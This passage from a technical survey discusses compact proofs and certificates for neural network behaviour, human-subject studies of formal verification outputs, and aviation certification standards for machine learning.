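The order of the list hardly matters. Removing the effect of position from the scores changed the average accuracy from 99.92% to 99.93%. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but this matters only when all four numbers are that small, which happens in roughly 0.01% of lists.

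### Counting cases instead of lists

There are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible lists. A proof can avoid checking most of them because the head takes a weighted average. The list (50, 10, 30, 20) shows why, if we ignore position for now. Before the head scales its weights to add up to 1, its total for this list is exactly halfway between its totals for (50, 10, 10, 20) and (50, 30, 30, 20). If the network gets both of those lists right, it must also get (50, 10, 30, 20) right.

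The program therefore needs to check only lists that contain a largest number, a last number, and copies of one other number, assuming the worst about their order. If the largest number is m, there are 1 + 4m + 2m² cases. The total for m from 0 to 63 is 178,816 cases, about 94 times fewer than the number of lists. For lists of 20 numbers, the same reasoning reduces about 10³⁶ lists to 1,576,576 cases.

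Gross and colleagues call this the cubic proof, because the number of operations it takes grows with the cube of the number of possible values (here 64). It also saves work by multiplying the network's matrices together once and reusing the results. The proof takes about 34 million operations, in which brute force could check about four lists. Checking every list by brute force takes about 140 trillion operations.

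To shorten the proof further, the program has to stop checking each possible third number separately. Because numbers well below the largest get little weight, it instead chooses a gap, usually between 1 and 5, and treats every number at least that far below the largest as if it were the most harmful of them. It leaves unverified any list where another number falls inside the gap. In the network that Gross and colleagues examined most closely, this alone excluded about 6.9% of lists.

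Bounding parts of the network separately weakens the guarantee further. Suppose two parts contribute k and −k to a score, where k is 0 or 100 depending on the input. The total is always 0, but a program that minimizes each part separately gets 0 and −100, so it has to allow for a total of −100. One remedy is to move the average of one part into the other before bounding them separately. This raised the guaranteed accuracy from 34.9% to 70.2% with about the same amount of computation.

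In all, Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies: brute force, the cubic proof, and 100 shorter variants. These are some of the averages over the 151 networks:

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic, attention scores reduced to their main pattern | 2²² | 67.5% | 2¹² |
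| Same, with a cheaper limit on what the pattern leaves out | 2²¹ | 31.6% | 2¹² |

The last column counts the values the proof still has to look up because the description doesn't predict them. Brute force looks up 64 answer scores for each of 64⁴ lists, or 2³⁰ values in total.

The cubic proof also worked on longer lists, with guarantees of 94.1% for 5 numbers, 91.4% for 10 and 88.4% for 20, each in under two minutes. Brute force on lists of 20 would take about 2⁷⁰ times as much computation as training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model.

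The shorter proofs are less convincing. Reducing the attention scores to their main pattern uses more understanding of the network, but at this size it took more operations than the plain sub-cubic proof and gave a slightly lower bound. Its advantage would appear only in networks with many more possible values. Across all the strategies, more understanding went with worse bounds, because shorter proofs discard more information. Within a single strategy, a more faithful description went with a better bound. For one strategy that relied on the main pattern, how completely the pattern described the scores accounted for about 41% of the variation in the bound between networks. A fair comparison of two descriptions therefore has to consider both how tight the bound is and how much computation the proof takes.

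These proofs are also less rigorous than the ones from formally verified checkers, because they rely on theorems proved on paper and programs that used floating-point arithmetic. Gross and colleagues leave the effects of rounding to future work.

### Small errors without a pattern

The 31.6% in the table comes from what Gross and colleagues consider the main obstacle. The head calculates its scores by multiplying four matrices, which produces a 64 × 64 matrix of scores. The dominant pattern in this matrix is that larger numbers get higher scores. By a standard measure of strength, this pattern averages about 7,800 and the next strongest 13. A short proof would calculate the main pattern and bound the remainder without multiplying out the whole matrix.

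The remainder really is small. In the network they examined most closely, after they removed the leading patterns from each matrix, it could change the difference between two scores by at most 1.85. But what was left of the four matrices looked like random noise, and they found no reason why the product of such matrices should stay small. Without a reason, the program has to assume that the errors in each matrix combine with those in the next in the most harmful way. The limit then depends on how much multiplication the program does:

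| Method | Limit on the remainder |
|---|---|
| Multiply all four matrices | 1.85 |
| Multiply some and bound the rest | 5.7 |
| Multiply together the most that each matrix can stretch a vector | about 43 |
| Bound the differences between entries, one matrix at a time | 97 |
| Multiply together the overall sizes of the matrices | 2,732 |

With a limit of 97, the proof fails for most lists. The network divides these scores by √32 before it calculates the weights, which reduces 97 to about 17. After the division, each increase of 1 in the number adds about 1.24 to its score, so the proof can show that the largest number gets the most weight only if it is at least 14 above every smaller number in the list. Only about 40% of lists meet that condition. With the true value of 1.85, the remainder is about 0.33 after the division, so a difference of 1 is enough.

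This happened inside one attention head. In a deeper network, each layer could multiply the limit again, so the limit could grow exponentially with the number of layers. The 2024 conference slides for *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* list this growth as an open problem.

### Settling for the typical case

Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case bounds with heuristic arguments about the typical case, and cite work by Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) on presuming that quantities are independent. Suppose 100 parts of a network each contribute an unexplained error of 0.01, which may be positive or negative. A proof has to allow for a total of 1, in case all the signs agree. If the signs are unrelated, the total is usually around 0.1, because the sum of random errors typically grows with the square root of their number. A heuristic argument would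 use the smaller figure unless someone found a reason to expect the signs to agree.

That gives up the guarantee, because a total of 1 is still possible. Training might even make it likely, since training adjusts all the weights together. An attacker could also search for inputs on which the errors reinforce one another, as Jia and Rinard did with rounding errors. A heuristic estimate is also harder to refute, because one violating input proves an UNSAT verdict wrong but is compatible with an estimate that violations are rare. In a safety check, such an argument would be useful evidence about accidents but could not replace a proof certificate.

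The slides mention two other options, sampling and fine-tuning. Sampling gives a statistical guarantee based on the inputs drawn. Fine-tuning trains the network further to match the description more closely and leave a smaller remainder. A proof obtained this way would apply only to the fine-tuned network, so an engineer would have to deploy that version and accept any loss of accuracy. Ayonrinde and Jaburi listed a 2025 paper on this approach as forthcoming, *Fine-tuning neural networks to match their interpretation* by Jaburi, Mehta, Noubir and Gross.

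### Two rival descriptions of one network

Compact proofs have already helped with a disagreement. The two incompatible explanations that Ayonrinde and Jaburi pointed to were about small ReLU networks that combine permutations. Each network receives two of the 120 possible rearrangements of five objects and must output the rearrangement that has the same effect as carrying out both.

Chughtai and colleagues argued in 2023 that such networks represent the rearrangements as matrices and multiply them. Stander, Yu and colleagues recreated the experiment in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) and concluded instead that each hidden unit tests whether the combined rearrangement belongs to a certain set, such as the set of rearrangements that send object 2 to place 4.

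Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both teams had correctly described individual units but not how the units work together. (This is Wilson Wu, not the Wu who led the work on VeriX.) In Wu and Jaburi's account, the network represents each rearrangement by how it shuffles a small set of vectors, such as five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. In this example, each of the 25 ordered pairs of vectors has at least one hidden unit. When the network adds up the units' contributions, the correct answer scores higher than the others by the same margin whatever the two inputs are.

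This symmetry makes a short proof possible:

1. Build an idealised network that follows the account exactly.
2. Run it once to find the correct answer's lead, which is the same for all 14,400 pairs of inputs.
3. For each pair, calculate a limit on how far the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones.
4. Count the pairs for which the lead is larger than this limit.

The proof took 0.75 seconds on average across 100 networks trained for the experiment, compared with 2.20 seconds for running a network on every input. It guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the networks and 0% for most of the others. A similar proof based on the account by Stander and colleagues guaranteed 0% for every network.

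After the failures, Wu and colleagues inspected the networks and found that 45 of the 100 did not follow their account. Some of these, for example, lacked units for certain pairs of vectors. The average guarantee for the other 55 was 91.7%. All 100 networks matched the earlier descriptions of individual units, so without the failed proofs, the researchers might have believed that they understood all the networks.

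But a bound of 0% doesn't prove a description false. Stander and colleagues' observations about the units were accurate, and Wu and colleagues accept that their program may have been more pessimistic than necessary. A tight bound is strong evidence for a description, but a useless one is only weak evidence against it, as a verifier's timeout is only weak evidence that a network is unsafe.

The proofs were better than the usual experiments at telling a correct account from an incorrect one. Stander and colleagues had tested their account by changing parts of the network and observing the effect. When Wu and colleagues repeated these tests on a network for which the account couldn't be right, the results still supported the account.

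This saved little time in practice, since checking these networks completely takes only about two seconds. Wu and colleagues also describe work by Yip and colleagues (2024) on networks that do modular arithmetic (addition that wraps around, as on a clock). Yip's team treated the sum over ReLU units as an approximation to an integral, which let them bound the network's error in linear time.

### What BlockCert certifies

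*BlockCert* (Andric, 2025) uses the word "certificate" for a different kind of guarantee on much larger networks, including language models with 1.1 billion and about 3 billion parameters.

A language model of this type is a stack of blocks, each with an attention part and a part made of ordinary units. BlockCert writes a replacement for a block in a standard format and measures how closely it reproduces the original. In Andric's experiments, every replacement has the same structure as the original and a copy of its weights, so their outputs differ only because two programs carry out the same calculation differently. BlockCert therefore doesn't simplify or explain anything, and Andric acknowledges that working out what the weights mean still takes interpretation.

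The certificate for a block records:

- the model, the block and the prompts used,
- the largest and average differences between the two versions' outputs on those prompts,
- the share of tokens (words or parts of words) for which the difference is below a threshold, such as 0.01,
- how far the replacement changes the model's prediction error, and
- cryptographic fingerprints of the files.

A block typically counts as certified if at least 94% of the tokens are within the threshold and tokens that account for at least 90% of the model's prediction error are almost unaffected. A separate program can repeat the measurements and compare the fingerprints.

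BlockCert was tested on very few inputs. The basic test on GPT-2 small used two prompts. For TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters, Andric used four short prompts with 90 tokens in total, and then a more varied set of ten with 251 tokens. The certificates cover only these prompts, and Andric states that they are no guarantee for unseen inputs. A BlockCert certificate is therefore a reproducible test result rather than a proof. The fingerprints would also be a sensible addition to proof certificates, because they tie a record to one exact network file.

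Andric also proved a theorem in Lean that bounds the error from replacing every block. Suppose block i's replacement differs from the original by at most εᵢ on every input, and block i magnifies differences by at most a factor of Lᵢ. Then the final outputs differ by at most the sum, over all blocks, of εᵢ times the product of the later blocks' factors. For TinyLlama, the εᵢ values come only from the test prompts, so the theorem's conditions aren't established for other inputs.

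Even on those prompts, the bound is far too large to be useful. For the five TinyLlama blocks Andric analysed in detail, the magnification limits ranged from about 160,000 to 600,000. If all 21 blocks after the first had a limit of 200,000, an error of 0.002 in the first could grow to more than 10¹⁰⁸. The largest difference Andric observed was 2.13. In another test, Andric altered the sixteenth of the 22 blocks, which changed that block's output by up to 4.26 and the final result by up to 42, so the six later blocks magnified the change only about tenfold. The attention head showed the same kind of gap between worst-case and actual errors, but a vastly smaller one.

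### Distributed information and missing reasons

Distributed representation didn't prevent valid proofs from following the mechanism in either the networks that find the largest number or the permutation networks. In the former, size corresponds to a direction across all 32 entries of a vector, so no single entry has to represent it, and the proofs use that direction. One can say that the network answered 40 because 40 lay furthest along this direction, and the bound shows how far that explanation can be trusted. The permutation networks are stronger evidence, because accurate descriptions of single units proved nothing there, while an account of how 25 pairs work together gave nearly complete guarantees.

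The copying step was harder. Gross and colleagues knew that the head copies the number with the most weight, and could confirm it by multiplying out the full table of 64 × 64 values. But they couldn't explain how the network's weights do this, and they found no proof that took less computation. The reason may be superposition, which arises because the network has to store 64 numbers in 32 dimensions.

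The noise in the attention scores could be a more lasting problem. Gross and colleagues speculate that many networks have no short, humanly understandable explanation for why small errors don't build up. If so, such a network could still be reliable, but the only way to prove it would be to do the arithmetic, as a verifier does. In 2025, Ayonrinde and Jaburi described scaling compact proofs to much larger models as an open problem. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) addresses a related task, the automatic discovery of circuits (the parts of a network that carry out a particular behaviour) with provable guarantees.

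All the compact proofs so far show that a network usually succeeds. An engineer with a failed safety check instead needs a proof that the network must fail on certain inputs and an account of the step responsible. The unreliable copying of small numbers is a modest example of such a step, because it predicts errors on lists like (3, 3, 3, 3). Gross and colleagues concentrated on lower bounds on accuracy, but they expect their methods would also give upper bounds without much difficulty.

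## Studies of whether people can use the records

Researchers have mostly judged the records described so far by their size, the time they take to compute, and whether a program accepts them. Engineers also have to draw the right conclusion from a record, but few studies have tested whether they do. Nearly all of those studies concern conventional software or simple simulated robots, not neural networks.

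### Bosch engineers and explained counterexamples

Kaleeswaran, Nordmann and colleagues (2023), in *A User Study for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results and their Explanation*, tested explained counterexamples with 13 engineers at Bosch, which makes automotive systems. The study used conventional systems, each with several components that had their own written requirements. A model checker (a program that explores every state a system model can reach) checked whether these requirements together guaranteed those of the whole system. If they didn't, it returned a counterexample listing the variables' values state by state.

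The engineers first worked from this raw output on a toy airbag system. Within fifteen days, they worked on a real Bosch power-steering system with an automatically generated explanation, which listed the conflicting components and requirements in near-English and marked the state where the fault appeared. In that state, one of the two redundant steering channels was "passive" when it should have been "master".

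| Engineers who (of 13) | Raw output, airbag | Explanation, power steering |
|---|---|---|
| Identified both conflicting components | 8 | 10 |
| Identified all the conflicting requirements | 4 | 9 |
| Gave the right reason for the conflict | 4 | 11 |
| Gave a correct fix | 4 | 9 |
| Described the correct behaviour | 4 | 7 |
| Called the output easy to understand | 6 | 12 |

All participants saw the raw output first, so practice may account for some of the improvement. A control group would have ruled this out, but *A User-Study Protocol for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results and their Explanation* (2021) justifies the design by the cost of engineers' working time, which limited the number of participants. Two other choices put the explanation at a disadvantage. The second system was harder (7 engineers called it difficult, compared with 2 for the airbag), and the researchers had already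 highlighted the conflicting requirements in the raw output. The explanation probably helped, but 13 participants are too few to show how much.

All 13 also agreed that the explanation made them more confident in their understanding. Such ratings are weaker evidence than the task results. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), useful explanations improved people's scores on a task, but in a survey of opinions alone, people might have rated empty explanations just as highly. Of the 9 Bosch engineers who had an opinion, only 4 thought they would use the explanations in their projects. The main obstacle was that their existing tools and processes didn't fit.

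The method relies on written requirements for individual components. It could report that a channel should have been "master" because that component had its own requirement. For ACAS Xu, a similar tool could report that the advisory was "clear of conflict" when property 3 required a turn, but it couldn't report what the hidden units should have done, because nobody has written requirements for them. A faulty network is also usually harder to fix, since it has to be retrained, whereas a Bosch engineer can edit the faulty requirement.

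### Judging whether a specification is right

After a check succeeds, a person mainly has to judge the property itself. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested how well people do this with signal temporal logic, a formal language for rules about how values change over time. The 62 participants, some with training in formal methods and some without, each saw 30 specifications for a team playing capture the flag on a grid. Such a specification might require the team to reach the flag within 20 steps and never come next to an opponent.

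The participants had to decide whether each specification was valid, meaning that every plan that met it would win. They could answer that it was valid, that no plan could meet it, or that some plan could meet it and still lose. On average, they were right 45% of the time. Half of the specifications were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have averaged 50%.

People tended to answer "valid". They were usually right about valid specifications and usually wrong about those that allowed a loss. In a safety check, wrongly accepting a specification is the worse error because it means approving a rule that permits an accident.

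Translating the formulas into English or drawing them as decision trees made no significant difference, although people preferred the English. The 13 participants familiar with formal methods tended to score somewhat higher, but they were as confident when wrong as when right. Siu and colleagues also examined 25 papers that claimed people could interpret such specifications, and found that none had tested the claim on anyone except its authors.

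Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL*, tried to improve the results by making people work through examples. Their 55 participants each judged ten specifications as "valid" or "invalid", so guessing would give 50%. Some participants had to draw three winning routes that met the specification before answering "valid", or one losing route that met it before answering "invalid".

| Group | Correct answers | Average time |
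|---|---|---|
| No routes required | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Routes required, no feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Routes required, with feedback on whether they met the specification | 67% | 40 minutes |

The differences in accuracy weren't significant, so the extra work helped little or not at all in a single session. The routes people drew suggest a reason. When a specification was invalid, those who answered wrongly were more likely to have drawn routes that met it. They had understood the rule well enough to find winning routes but missed the losing one. One participant imagined a robot that was trying to get caught, which is close to how a verifier searches.

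Judging statements about ordinary programs also seems to be hard. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026), 86 people judged whether logical statements correctly described what a function does, and they did so poorly and with too much confidence. But careful reading can catch errors that a proof doesn't. For *AuXSpec* (2026), which is about translating descriptions of programs into formal specifications, a researcher with experience of the proof assistant Lean compared 300 reference problems with their descriptions. The set turned out to contain 14 specification errors, and this review alone found 9 of them. In each of the 9, someone had already proved a theorem about the wrong statement. Only one person did the review, so it is hard to say how many errors it missed.

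These results may be too pessimistic for properties like those of ACAS Xu. Property 3 fits in one sentence and has no time limits, whereas the game required people to consider whole sequences of moves. Most of the players were also new to the task, while a certification engineer would know the aircraft. The results are more worrying for controllers that act over time, because their specifications also have to cover sequences.

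### The missing test of explanations for networks

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested whether people can use formal explanations of neural networks. Boumazouza and colleagues compared their explanations with earlier ones by size and by the time taken to compute them. Krishnamurthy and colleagues scored their language model's accounts of hardware faults against the right answers, but didn't test whether reading them helped engineers find faults faster.

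An explanation's size is a rough guide to whether people could read it. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) cites a study by Ramaswamy and colleagues in which most people preferred explanations with fewer than 16 concepts and were most accurate with at most 8. Most of the formal explanations in the 2026 paper meet that limit. VeriX's explanations of digits averaged 181 pixels, but pixels and concepts aren't quite comparable, because people can take in a patch of pixels at a glance. Explanations for a controller with five named inputs would fall within the limit even if they included every input.

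*Logic-Based Explainability* (2024) acknowledges that formal explanations can be far too large for a person to understand, and describes probabilistic explanations as a remedy. These use fewer features but guarantee only that the chance of a different output stays below a threshold. That is a reasonable trade-off for a reader who wants the main reason for an output, but in a safety check, the rare inputs that give a different output may be the ones that matter.

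The task in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) would be a good starting point for the missing study of verified explanations. Participants saw a graph with a heatmap of the parts that a simulated AI had used, and predicted how the AI would classify the graph. The researchers varied how much of each heatmap was correct, from 100% down to 55%. The new study could give engineers verified explanations of why several inputs broke a safety property, then ask them which new inputs would break it. Comparing verified explanations with attribution scores would show whether the proof makes any difference to the reader.

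### What aviation certification asks for

In aviation, a certification authority may read the record. The usual software standard is DO-178C, known in Europe as ED-12C. Under it, engineers divide a system's requirements into more detailed ones for each piece of software, and link every detailed requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. A reviewer can trace a requirement to its code, or a line of code back to its requirement, and can easily spot code that serves no requirement.

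A conventional collision-avoidance program might contain a line that orders a turn when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching, and a reviewer could trace that line to a requirement like property 3. An ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 weights, and no group of them implements property 3. The program that runs the network is short and easy to trace, but the same program could run a network that steered towards the intruder.

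Clavière and colleagues give another reason why the standard doesn't fit. Even if engineers could write a complete specification for a network, training wouldn't guarantee that the network met it. The target is still strict, and they cite a typical requirement that the probability of a catastrophic failure be below one in a billion per hour of flight.

A joint report by SAE International and EUROCAE similarly found existing standards inadequate for certifying AI in safety-critical systems, as Warwick reported in *Standards Developers Identify Concerns, Next Steps For Certifying AI*. EUROCAE invited comments on the two bodies' replacement standard for machine learning, ED-324 (ARP6983 in the United States), in *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025). Slides from SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) gave a publication target of June 2026, but EUROCAE has also listed 31 December 2026. The standard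 does not appear to have been published yet.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency has gone furthest in describing a substitute for tracing requirements to individual weights. Its *Concept Paper*, now in its second issue, gives guidance for machine learning that assists people (Level 1) or works together with them (Level 2). The central idea is learning assurance, in which the developer traces requirements to the data and the trained model, documents how the training was managed, and shows that the model performs well enough on independent data and remains stable when its inputs change.

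This is still guidance, but EASA has since proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. EASA published the proposal on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that it covers the same two levels, and that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply it to particular areas of aviation. A network that steered an unmanned aircraft with nobody able to intervene would presumably fall outside both levels.

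Proof certificates could supply part of this evidence. A certificate for property 3 links a requirement to the network as a whole for every input the property covers, which no test set can do. Certificates could also reduce the work of approving tools. Under DO-178C, a tool needs qualification when it replaces a required check and nobody verifies its output. A proof checker verifies the verifier's output, so an applicant might be able to qualify the small checker instead of the large verifier. But a certificate can't restore the link from a requirement to particular weights, and it covers only the requirements that people were able to write down.

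### One record for two readers

A person can use only a few reasons, not the full list of steps that a proof checker needs. For a violation, however, the same short record works for both. An ACAS Xu counterexample consists of a distance, two angles and two speeds, which a program can run through the network and an engineer can read.

Even a minimized proof of an UNSAT verdict can contain tens of thousands of vectors, too many for a person to read. Showing people a "verified" label instead isn't enough either. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) told some participants that a program giving investment advice had been formally verified, and this had almost no effect on their trust in it. In *LeanSide* (2026), students saw a computer check their mathematical proofs. A "verified" mark on a whole proof didn't immediately make them more confident in it, but their confidence rose once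 they had checked that each step, as translated for the computer, matched what they meant. The work on specifications shows that such confidence can be misplaced, though comparing the translation with the intended meaning is the right check to make.

A record could serve both a person and a proof checker if it paired a short statement with a certificate that proves exactly that statement. For the three-input controller in the section on explanations, the person would read that x₁ = 1 was enough to make the output unsafe, and the checker would verify the certificate for that claim. If a language model wrote the statement separately, the statement might be wrong even if the certificate was valid.

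The short layer also has to include the property, because a valid proof of the wrong rule is useless. People are poor at spotting wrong rules by reading them. Hurley and colleagues suggest that software could generate edge cases for people to examine, and a verifier is well suited to this. For property 3, it could show an encounter at 1,800 feet that the rule covers and one at 1,801 feet that it doesn't, so that the engineer can check whether that is the intended boundary. If someone had swapped the two distance limits, the verifier would find no encounter that the rule covers, and the engineer would see the mistake without reading a formula.
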